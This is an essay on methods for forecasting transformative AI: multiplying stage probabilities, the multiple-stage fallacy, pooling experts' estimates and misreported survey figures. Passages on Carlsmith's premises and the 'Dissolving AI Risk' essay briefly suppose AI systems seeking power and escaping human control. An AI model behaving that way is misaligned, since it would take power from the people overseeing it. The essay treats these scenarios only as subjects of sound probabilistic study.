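The same critic asked what the 60% for algorithms means. If it means algorithms that would produce AGI with unlimited computation, 60% seems very low. If it means algorithms about as efficient as the brain, the estimate counts the same doubt twice, once here and again in the stage on running costs. The authors replied that they meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with *realistic* amounts of time and computation.

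That makes the stage clearer, but it also shows an overlap. The 16% estimate still includes a 40% chance for ranges above ten brains, the lowest of which would have cost about $25 million an hour in 2023. If the algorithms already work with realistic amounts of computation, much of that 40% should be removed. Removing all four of those ranges and spreading their probability over the other six raises the estimate from 16% to 26%.

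Some of the stages may not be necessary. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI covers systems that automate science without robots, so an estimate for it does not need the robot stage. Faster learning may not be necessary either. People learn most physical skills within ten years, and a company could run thousands of copies of an AI that practice in parallel and share what they learn. The authors answered that practice in the real world is slow and expensive, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Their essay describes an AI chef that has to bake a hundred soufflés one after another because it improves its technique after each.

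Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who consider a stage unnecessary to set its probability to 100%. Doing so for robots and faster learning raises the result from 0.4% to only 1.7%. They also said in the discussion that they would give a higher probability for an easier target, such as AI that more than doubles the size of the world economy. Their 0.4% estimate therefore does not apply to transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it.

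A harder problem is that success in one stage can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms could run on expensive chips, for example, and very capable AI could make do with clumsy robots. The critic compared this to adding five independent quantities, each equally likely to be above or below average. The chance that all five are above average is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, but the chance that their *sum* is above average is 50%. The authors replied that they had used conditional probabilities. But multiplying conditional probabilities still gives the chance that every stage succeeds separately, and transformative AI could arrive without that.

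Another critic objected that the essay orders some stages by logic and others by time. If the first five stages have only a 1% chance of being complete by 2043, then in the rare cases where they are, they were probably completed just before the deadline. That would leave very little time for a war or pandemic to derail progress, so the critic argued that a 62% chance of derailment is much too high. The authors replied that the last five factors cover disruptions *before* AGI is widely used, in a world that would otherwise have reached it in time.

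On that reading, the order is consistent, but each factor still has to take account of the earlier ones. A world on course to make enough chips for AGI would probably make many of them outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. The authors called this a great criticism and accepted that their figure for war might be too pessimistic. Strict regulation would also slow progress in algorithms and chips, so it is less likely in a world where both have advanced fast enough.

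The list also includes five events that could push the world off course but none that could put it back. The second critic suggested three that could, namely an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If, for illustration, each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on course, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. An investment boom could not make up for a delay of decades, but the forecasters still called it "very reasonable" to include such events.

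They anticipated the complaint that multiplying ten factors always gives a tiny answer, since the factors would have to average 79% for the product to reach even 10%. In response, they applied the same framework to 2100 and got 41%. This shows that the framework can produce a high number, but the longer deadline also removes most of the difficulty, because by 2100 several factors are close to 100% and it hardly matters how strongly they are correlated.

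### Which factors have changed since 2023?

The evidence on running costs has changed most. Redwood Research found that AI costs about 3% as much as a person on METR's tasks. Those tasks are far from "nearly all" human work, so this does not refute the essay's estimate for the brain. But when AI has become able to do a task, it has usually been cheap to run, which is close to the condition this factor covers.

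Developers have also raised far more money than the essay predicted. It argued that a single company was unlikely to raise $100 billion to $1 trillion for AGI, but Wiblin estimates that the industry is investing about $600 billion in 2026 alone. The 46% for chips and electricity should go up, but not close to 100%, because the supply of chip-making machines still grows slowly.

Progress in programming and mathematics is a reason to raise the 60% for algorithms. There is less reason to raise the 40% for faster learning, because AI is still much worse at messy work such as running a shop. This is another example of the soufflé problem, since a manager may wait months to find out whether a decision was good.

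The short pauses at AI companies in 2026 and the voluntary American safety accord are not strong reasons to change the 70% estimate for regulation. AI's recent record is little help in estimating the risk from war, pandemics and depressions, although they now have fewer years in which to interfere before 2043.

If a reader raises the probability for algorithms to 85%, for faster learning and running costs to 60% each, and for chips and electricity to 70%, and leaves the other stages unchanged, the product is still only 4.8%. Better evidence about single stages therefore matters less than whether all ten stages are necessary and whether each probability is properly conditional on the earlier stages succeeding.

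### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of underestimate the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his account, it combines three mistakes:

- People do not update enough on the earlier stages. Someone who doubts all of them rarely imagines how much she would have changed her mind by the time most had happened.
- People avoid extreme probabilities, so they give a stage 60% or 70% when 97% would be right.
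- People leave out routes to the outcome that skip one of the stages.

His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver described "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to an overall chance of about 2% (0.5⁶ is 1.6%). Trump won the nomination the next year.

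Trump's victory alone does not discredit the forecast. The mistake was to keep using 50%. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Trump's support was weak, which gave him a 40% chance of surviving each stage, and a 20% chance that it was strong, which gave him 90%. His chance at any single stage is then exactly 50%, but his chance of surviving all six is

0.8 × 0.4⁶ + 0.2 × 0.9⁶ = 11%.

If he survived the first five, his chance at the sixth would be 87%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Silver's forecast as a warning and argue that they avoided its mistake, because some of their conditional probabilities differ greatly from their unconditional ones. For example, they expect chip factories to be built much faster in a world on course for AGI. This is a fair defense of that factor, but it does not address the overlap between algorithms and running costs.

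The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the name "multiple stage fallacy". He thinks Yudkowsky has identified real mistakes, namely treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly, but that some readers remember only the name and reject any argument with several stages. He jokingly calls the belief that the chain rule is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Good forecasters often break questions into stages, and critics of the method have offered little evidence that it produces low estimates in general.

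Byrnes is right that the number of stages does not make an estimate wrong, but small mistakes matter more when there are more stages. A forecaster who never gives any stage more than 80% cannot get above 11% with ten stages, even if every stage is nearly certain.

One commenter, perhaps joking, multiplied the probabilities of judging each of six stages correctly, with each probability lower than the last, and concluded that a six-stage estimate has only an 8% chance of being sound. This argument has the same flaw, because someone who has judged the first five stages well is probably good at judging such stages and likely to get the sixth right too.

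### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used stages in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His event is different from the arrival of transformative AI, and only his first premise is about timing. He gave these probabilities, each assuming the earlier premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation (65%).
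2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Building versions that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but are still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

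He defends this method because it shows where people disagree. Two readers who both say 5% may have opposite reasons, and estimating each premise separately reveals them. He accepts that a long list of premises could lower the final estimate, so he also restates the argument with fewer.

Multiplying his six factors in pairs gives 52%, 26% and 38%, and the product is still 5%. Merging premises therefore tests the estimate only if a forecaster judges each merged premise afresh. If she considered the third and fourth premises as a single question and gave it 40% instead of 26%, the result would be 8%, and she would have to decide which answer she believed.

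A forecaster can also test her estimates by changing the order of the stages, because the chain rule gives the same product in either order. Suppose she gives a 46% chance to enough chips and a 70% chance to no disruptive war if there are enough chips, which makes 32% for both. Starting with war instead, she gives a 75% chance to no disruptive war and a 60% chance to enough chips if there is none, which makes 45%. At least one of these products must be wrong. In the first order, she may have overlooked that making enough chips is evidence that no war has interrupted production.

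Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises. A later analysis converted these to log-odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, so reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others. If the correlations were independent and each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of at most two being negative would be 0.4%.

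The correlations are not independent, however, because they all come from the same few people. The analysis also left out one reviewer and filled in five numbers for another, Nate Soares, who had given only combined figures. It split those figures evenly into factors of 97% to 98%. Such high numbers from one reviewer on five premises make the correlations more positive, so they are weak evidence that people's errors are related in general.

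The idea behind it is still sound. The fast and slow worlds in the first example could also be two reviewers, one who gives every stage a 90% chance and one who gives every stage 10%. If the first stages happen, a reader should trust the 90% reviewer more about the next one, even without understanding why she was right. This adjustment is easy to miss because it requires the reader to change how much he trusts a person, as well as his opinion about the next stage.

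### How descriptions change probabilities

The way a question divides up an event also affects how likely people think the event is. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. On average, the students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When the question split the same deaths into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

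Tversky and Koehler's *support theory* explains this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

If someone unpacks A into two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, their combined support is at least as large as that of A:

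*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

Listing possibilities reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. Suppose "AI arrives in time" has a support of 4 and "it does not" has 6, so the judged probability of arrival is 40%. If unpacking the second description into regulation, war, high costs and missing algorithms doubles its support to 12, the judged probability of arrival falls to 25%. Some of that fall may be justified if the person had forgotten about war. But if unpacking the ways to succeed had instead doubled the support for arrival to 8, the same person might have gone up to 57%.

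Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come close to demonstrating this in an appendix, where they list 20 scenarios without transformative AGI and two with it. Counting each equally would give a "neutral" starting probability of 2/22, or 9%. They acknowledge that listing two failures and 20 successes would have given 91%. The resulting probability therefore depends more on how finely they divided failure and success into scenarios than on how likely AGI is.

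Listing many ways to succeed can make an estimate too high, which is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose someone names ten routes to transformative AI and gives each an 8% chance. Adding them gives 80%, but that is correct only if no two routes could both work. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. If the true chance for each route is also only 3%, the total falls to 26%. People usually just say that there are many ways for something to happen, without showing a calculation, which makes the exaggeration harder to spot.

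### Two stages before 2030

An estimate for 2030 can use as few as two stages: a capable system appears, and then society begins to transform. But the second factor is easy to get wrong. Suppose the imaginary forecaster who gave a 45% chance that a system able to do most cognitive work appears before 2030 also gives a median delay of three years between that system and transformation. She might multiply 45% by 50% and get 22.5%.

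That is too high, because few of the possible arrival dates leave close to three years before 2030. The second factor has to be the probability that transformation begins *before 2030* if the system appears before 2030. Adding the probabilities for her three possible arrival years, as in the earlier table of delays, gives 12%, so the correct second factor is 26%.

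## How should estimates from different people, models and conditions be combined?

Estimates can be averaged only if they concern the same event, deadline and condition. Even then, there are several ways to average them, and in one simple case the results range from 19% to 37%. The right method depends mostly on why the forecasters or models disagree.

### Which estimates belong together?

Shane Legg gives a probability of 65% or more that minimal AGI will exist by the end of 2029. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The average of 65% and 1% is 33%, but the two forecasts are about different events, so 33% is not the probability of either one. A reader has to convert such estimates to the same event before combining them, and each conversion needs an assumption that the original forecaster may not share.

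Changing the deadline requires an assumption about how the probability is spread over the years. In 2022, Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of arrival in the first seven of those years, which end in late 2029, is

1 − 0.68^(7/20) = 13%.

If the hazard rate rises over time, the figure is lower. About four of the seven years have also passed without such AI, and the same hazard rate gives only 5.6% for the remaining three. But the group made this forecast before ChatGPT came out, so 5.6% is nobody's current opinion. Leaving an old forecast out is usually better than converting it.

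Converting an estimate for one event into an estimate for another requires a conditional probability, such as the one that turned Scott Alexander's 32% for AGI into roughly 8% for AI doing half of all knowledge work. Some answers, such as Demis Hassabis's "2029 or 2030" and the shares of researchers in the Cybernews poll, cannot be converted at all. The LEAP experts' 20% is only an upper limit for 2029, so averaging it with other numbers would wrongly treat it as an estimate.

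### Removing a condition

The law of total probability turns conditional estimates into an unconditional one:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

It holds because A can happen either with B or without it, and these cases do not overlap. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI before 2030 a 40% chance if nobody deliberately slows AI down and a 10% chance if somebody does. She thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. Her unconditional probability is

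0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 10% = 31%.

Published forecasts often include only the first of these numbers. A reader who knows the 40% and agrees that a slowdown is 30% likely can still work out that the overall probability is at least 28%, its value if a slowdown makes arrival impossible. It is probably no more than 40%, since a slowdown would hardly make early arrival more likely.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts have this gap. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of an AI that beats the best experts at virtually everything before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader has to supply the probability of a slowdown and the probability that such AI arrives before 2028 despite one. If these are 30% and 10%, as in the example, the range becomes 27.5% to 48.5%. The short pauses at AI companies in 2026 help only a little in estimating the probability of a slowdown.

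A forecast that assumes nobody could slow AI down also differs from one that covers only the cases where nobody does. People are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing fast, so slow progress is more common in the cases without a slowdown than in all cases. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that without a slowdown, transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2030 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Suppose also that the chance of a slowdown is 50% if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow, or 30% overall. The probability of transformative AI before 2030 is then 45% if nobody could slow AI down, and 35% in the cases where nobody does.

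If slowdowns were impossible, the chance of arrival would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%, or 45%. But the cases in which no slowdown happens have a total probability of 70%, made up of 25% with fast progress and 45% with slow progress. The chance of arrival in those cases is

(0.25 × 80% + 0.45 × 10%) / 0.70 = 35%.

The law of total probability uses the 35%. A forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress is closer in meaning to the 45%, and using the 45% would make the final answer seven percentage points too high.

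Other forecasters assume that no catastrophe comes first. Samotsvety's members gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. If a reader thinks such a catastrophe is 10% likely and would end AI development, the unconditional figure is 0.90 × 81%, or 73%. The same members gave AGI, defined similarly to transformative AI, a 73% chance by 2100 without that condition, which is consistent with about a 10% risk of an earlier catastrophe. The correction is much smaller for 2030. A 1% chance of a catastrophe in the next three years would lower a 15% estimate only to 14.85%.

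### Combining models

To combine models, a forecaster gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and averages their cumulative probabilities for every date:

P(by *t*) = *w*₁P₁(by *t*) + *w*₂P₂(by *t*) + …

This produces a *mixture*, a timeline that keeps the early probability from the faster models and the late probability from the slower ones. Averaging the models' median years loses that information. The table shows two imaginary models with hazard rates that are constant from the end of 2026.

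| Timeline | Probability before 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 40.5% | End of 2030 |
| Slow model | 5.1% | End of 2066 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 22.8% | May 2037 |
| One model with the average of the two medians | 9.0% | End of 2048 |

Averaging the medians would give an arrival date more than eleven years later than the mixture does, and less than half the mixture's probability for 2030.

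A mixture makes most sense when one of the models is roughly right and nobody knows which. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this case to defend this kind of averaging. Each model's weight is then the probability that it is the right one. These weights are often guesses, as Tom Davidson's were for his three ways of counting trials. Closely related models should share a weight. If a reader counted the AI Futures Project's five projections as separate models, added one rival and weighted all six equally, five-sixths of the weight would go to forecasts that rely heavily on the same report about one company.

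The weights should change as evidence comes in. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, present a theorem by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa under which each new weight is proportional to the old weight multiplied by the probability that the model gave to what happened. They illustrate it with two equally expert people at a horse race. One thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar had won the day before, and the other very unlikely. Once the two read in a newspaper that Sugar won, the first person's opinion about today's race should count for more.

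The fast model in the table gave a 59.5% chance that nothing would arrive before 2030, and the slow model gave 94.9%. If nothing arrives by then, the fast model's weight falls from 50% to

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.949) = 38.5%.

The mixture's probability of arrival in the following three years is then 18.7%, down from 22.8% for the three years before, although neither model's hazard rate has changed. Other evidence can move the weights in the opposite direction. If METR is right about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work, the weight on a model that gave that result a 20% chance should increase fivefold relative to the weight on a model that gave it 4%.

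### Combining people

Statisticians have studied how to combine experts' probabilities for decades, and by 1986 there were enough proposals for Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, to publish a classification of them with an annotated bibliography. Forecasters mostly use three methods: the ordinary average (or *linear pool*), the median, and the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To pool *n* people's odds, a forecaster multiplies them and takes the *n*th root:

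pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The result is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds.

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a 9% probability of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030, and superforecasters gave 1%. These two estimates can properly be combined. With equal weights, the linear pool is 5% and the geometric pool is 3.1%. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead, the linear pool would have fallen only to 4.55%, but the geometric pool would have fallen to 1.0%.

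The geometric pool therefore gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, which is good only if they have reason to be. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* described ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about 1%, which would make lottery tickets a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence, and only the tenth has looked it up and found that every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 contains it. The estimates are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the estimates gives the same result for both.

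The median ignores how far away the extreme answers are. That protects it from careless respondents, but it also discards whatever the outliers know.

#### The theory

The main theoretical argument for the geometric pool is *external Bayesianity*. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, define this as getting the same group opinion whether people pool their probabilities before or after they update on shared evidence. Suppose Maria gives transformative AI before 2030 a 50% chance and Tom gives it 10%. They then see evidence that both agree had a 60% chance of appearing if such AI is coming before 2030 and a 20% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by three, so Maria moves to 75% and Tom to 25%.

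| Order | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 56% | 50% |
| Update, then pool | 50% | 50% |

Geometric pooling gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined, because evidence that triples everyone's odds also triples the geometric mean of those odds. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, no other kind of pool has this property. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without it, someone could influence a group's opinion by choosing when to reveal information.

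Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried about the linear pool's failure, because Raiffa's theorem explains it. Maria had given the evidence a 40% chance of appearing and Tom only 24%, so her weight should rise from 50% to 62.5%. Updating first and then pooling with the new weights also gives 56%. The answers differ only if the weights stay fixed, and there is a good case for changing them.

The geometric pool also has a problem, which *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats as decisive. Suppose three experts divide the future into arrival before 2030, arrival later, and no arrival at all. Each gives 50% to a different possibility and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric pool gives each possibility 32.5%, so the total is slightly less than 100%. They can be rescaled to a third each, but then the pooled probability for "before 2030" depends on whether anyone asked about the other two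 possibilities separately. Probabilities from the linear pool always add up to 100%. The discrepancy is small here, and it does not arise for a single yes-or-no question.

Dietrich and List think the choice should depend on what information people have. The geometric pool suits people who interpret the same evidence differently. If their evidence is separate, any kind of average can be badly wrong. Suppose everyone starts with a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and researchers at two companies each see an unpublished result that moves them to 25%. Each result triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. If the results are independent, together they raise the odds ninefold to 1:1, a probability of 50%, whereas any average of the two estimates is 25%.

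Forecasters of transformative AI mostly read the same surveys and METR reports, so their agreement should not make the pooled probability much more extreme than the individual ones. People inside AI companies may have separate evidence, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it overlaps.

#### The record

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 forecasters had answered. The geometric mean of the odds was more accurate than the average or the median. Accuracy improved again when they *extremized* the result, raising the pooled odds to a power above 1 to push the probability further from 50%.

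A later comparison used about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

| Method | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
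| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the score by 0.013 to 0.016, while switching from the average to the geometric mean improved it by only 0.006 to 0.008. This is a reason to care more about how recent a 2030 estimate is than about the formula for combining estimates. Extremizing did not help on these questions. On 330 of the more recent questions, the methods scored almost the same, at 0.094, 0.091 and 0.090.

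These results modestly favor the geometric mean, but they come from hundreds of questions that resolved soon enough to score. Nobody has a comparable record for questions about unprecedented events. There is also still a theoretical case for linear pooling when one forecaster understands the situation correctly and the others do not.

Published group estimates already reflect a choice about how to combine individual answers. AI Impacts averages its respondents' curves, LEAP reports medians, and Samotsvety removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds. Their figures would still differ somewhat if all three groups had collected the same set of answers.

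### One disagreement, three answers

The choice matters most when an estimate has several stages. Suppose transformative AI before 2030 requires two stages, and each expert estimates the probability of the second assuming the first succeeds. Expert A gives 90% and 80%, which multiply to 72%. Expert B gives 20% and 10%, which multiply to 2%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each expert's stages, then average the products | 37% |
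| Average the experts at each stage, then multiply the averages | 25% |
| Multiply each expert's stages, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 19% |

The 37% is correct if one expert is right about both stages and each is equally likely to be that expert. The 25% comes from multiplying 55% by 45%, which assumes that knowing which expert is right about the first stage doesn't help predict which is right about the second, so it gives equal weight to all four combinations of their estimates, including A's 90% for the first stage with B's 10% for the second.

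That assumption is usually wrong, because reviewers who are right about early stages deserve more trust on later ones. If the first stage succeeds, A's weight should rise from 50% to 0.9/1.1, or 82%. The pooled probability of the second stage is then 67% instead of 45%, and multiplying it by the first stage's 55% gives 37% again.

The method behind the 19% treats both overall forecasts as readings of the same evidence, without assuming that either expert is entirely right, and gives B's near-certainty heavy weight. That makes it unsuitable if you think B is merely overconfident. The result also depends on the order of the steps, since taking the geometric mean at each stage gives 60% and 40%, which multiply to 24%.

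### Should a forecaster report the mean or the spread?

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, uses a similar calculation. It estimates the risk that AGI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, which is a different event from the arrival of transformative AI. For the essay, 42 people gave probabilities for several stages like Joe Carlsmith's. Ordinary ways of combining their answers gave a risk between 10% and 50%, but the essay's headline figure was 1.6%.

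The method came from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A computer draws a probability for each stage from the spread of answers, multiplies these probabilities, and repeats this many times. Each run represents a world we might live in. Since every stage has to happen, one low probability makes the product low, so most of the products are small. The author concluded that we are more likely than not to live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

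This can be true even when the average is not small, as with the two experts. Combining their answers at random gives four equally likely products: 72%, 16%, 9% and 2%. Their mean is 25%, but three of the four are well below it, and their median is 12.5%. A person can correctly say both that the probability is 25% and that we probably live in a world where it is 16% or less.

The mean is the right number for someone who has to make a decision now. On these assumptions, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens is worth 25 cents, and most of that value comes from the one world with a 72% chance. Independent draws cannot lower the mean, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages. A headline estimate far below the mean comes from summarizing the spread differently. For example, taking the geometric mean of the odds for the same four products gives a probability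 of 15%.

The essay's author had good reason to show the spread, because it indicates what research could reveal. If the probability is either 72% or 2%, finding out which would be very valuable. But a "world where the probability is 2%" has a clear meaning only if people could learn some fact that would move their estimate to 2%. Otherwise the spread is just a record of disagreement. Drawing each stage's estimate independently also pairs one person's optimism about one stage with another's pessimism about the next, which ignores the chance that the same person is right about every stage.

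### Which facts would change the estimate?

Conditional trees are a way to find those facts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which earlier events would greatly change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if that event did or did not happen.

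The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which depends on both how far an answer would move someone's estimate and how likely that answer is. A simple version of the idea works for timelines too. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI before 2030 a 15% chance. She thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can run a small business profitably by the end of 2027. If it can, she will move to 36%, and if not, to 6%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.30 × 36% + 0.70 × 6% is 15%. On average, she expects the answer to move her by

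0.30 × 21 + 0.70 × 9 = 12.6 percentage points.

A more dramatic event might move her estimate to 90%, but if it has only a 1% chance of happening, its expected effect is 1.5 points. She would learn much more by watching the small business.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting platforms. But the best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a failure to respond effectively, scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible value. Only eight people made most of the forecasts, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. The process was also expensive, and most of the experts were already very worried about AI, while the superforecasters were skeptical.

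Conditional answers are also easy to mistake for claims about causes. In the experts' average answers, extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems had seriously restricted people's lives somewhere by 2030, for example by freezing their assets. One reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into making AI safer. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that participants in another study, many of them the same people, would lower their estimates after warnings that involved deaths or great damage. Both views can be right, because a warning can be evidence that AI is dangerous and also lead people to reduce the danger.

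The institute put several of the questions on a public platform, where Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each with the question about extinction. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that readers can also use someone else's tree with their own numbers. Someone who agrees with the forecaster above on the 36% and 6%, but thinks AI has a 60% chance of running a small business profitably by the end of 2027, would give transformative AI before 2030 a probability of 24%. The two would disagree only about whether AI will run the business profitably, which they can check two years before the deadline.

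## Where do reports and policy documents go wrong, and how should an estimate be written?

Many mistakes about AI timelines occur when writers summarize a forecast. They drop a condition, replace one event with another, or report a date by which something could happen as the date when it will. Careful research organizations make these mistakes too, and the resulting number can be several times too high or too low. Writers can avoid most of them by stating which event an estimate covers, by what date, on what condition and according to whom.

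### How a share of votes became a "23% chance"

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results of its LEAP surveys, writing that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance of a 'rapid' AI progress scenario" by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. Most readers would assume that the institute had asked experts how likely this scenario was.

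The 23% was in fact a predicted share of votes, not a probability, as Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast. A prediction that Joe Biden would win 55% of the national vote in 2020 did not mean that he had a 55% chance of becoming president.

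The blogger titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, separated three questions:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, but it described the second in a footnote and reported the answers in its main text as if it had asked the first.

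These questions have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. Her answer to the second question should then be

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%.

If she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, she should still answer 28%. According to titotal, the first two answers agree only if she is certain the panel will be right. This claim is slightly too strong, because the two kinds of error can cancel. If the chance of a mistaken "rapid" were 3% instead of 20%, her answer would be 23% again. But someone who sees only the result can't know whether the errors canceled.

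Running the calculation backward shows how misleading the reported figure could be. If an expert with the same 90% and 20% gave 23% as her answer to the second question, her own probability of rapid progress would be

(0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 4%.

The best answer to the third question depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the institute scores by squared error, she should answer 36%, the average of the two shares weighted by their probabilities. If it scores by absolute error, she should answer 20%, the share she thinks 77% likely. LEAP uses squared error, but titotal doubts that many people worked out the best answer during a long survey. The question alone took up three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had answered the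 wrong version.

The institute's method works when future panelists will agree with each other and be right. Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. They would all agree, so the true share will be close to 0% or 100%. If answers are scored by squared error, a forecaster who gives an eruption a 30% chance does best by answering 30%. Her answer therefore matches her probability, although Bouchard could not see how such an answer reveals one. Panelists are much less likely to agree and be right about AI progress than about a volcano. They disagreed even about the AI of 2025, and some thought that the slow scenario had already happened.

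By early December, the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question could not be scored, but panelists' votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what other panelists will say. He also objected that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so one flawed question out of 18 did little harm.

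titotal accepted the last point, but argued that a single answer cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may trust the panel and think rapid progress is as likely as not, or he may think that the panel will choose at random. The suggested remedy is to ask people for their own probability of rapid progress first, then for the panel's likely choice and for the share of panelists who would agree with them. Only the first answer could not be scored, and it is the one most readers want.

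The corrected sentence can still be misread, because respondents had only three scenarios to choose from. A future without any new cancer cures counts as "rapid" if it is closer to that scenario than to the moderate one, and a complete standstill counts as "slow". Even a direct answer of 23% would therefore not be the probability that AI does everything in the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors agreed that the announcement should have mentioned this. The scenarios also concerned what AI *can* do, while the announcement described the slow one as falling short of "transformative impact", which depends on how people use AI.

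### Estimates that lose their condition

In its eighth LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This is the second of titotal's three questions, so the answers can at least be read as probabilities, although they still concern the panel's verdict. The heading above the results gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which is misleading because that date assumes the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert thought this 80% likely, so the unconditional probability by 2050 is about 40%.

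The same post defines AGI twice. In the main text, the standard is a 90th-percentile professional, with a limit on cost. In a footnote, a system must outperform the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. A system that beats most lawyers but not the best ones could meet only the first definition, and one that outperforms the best humans but is very expensive could meet only the second.

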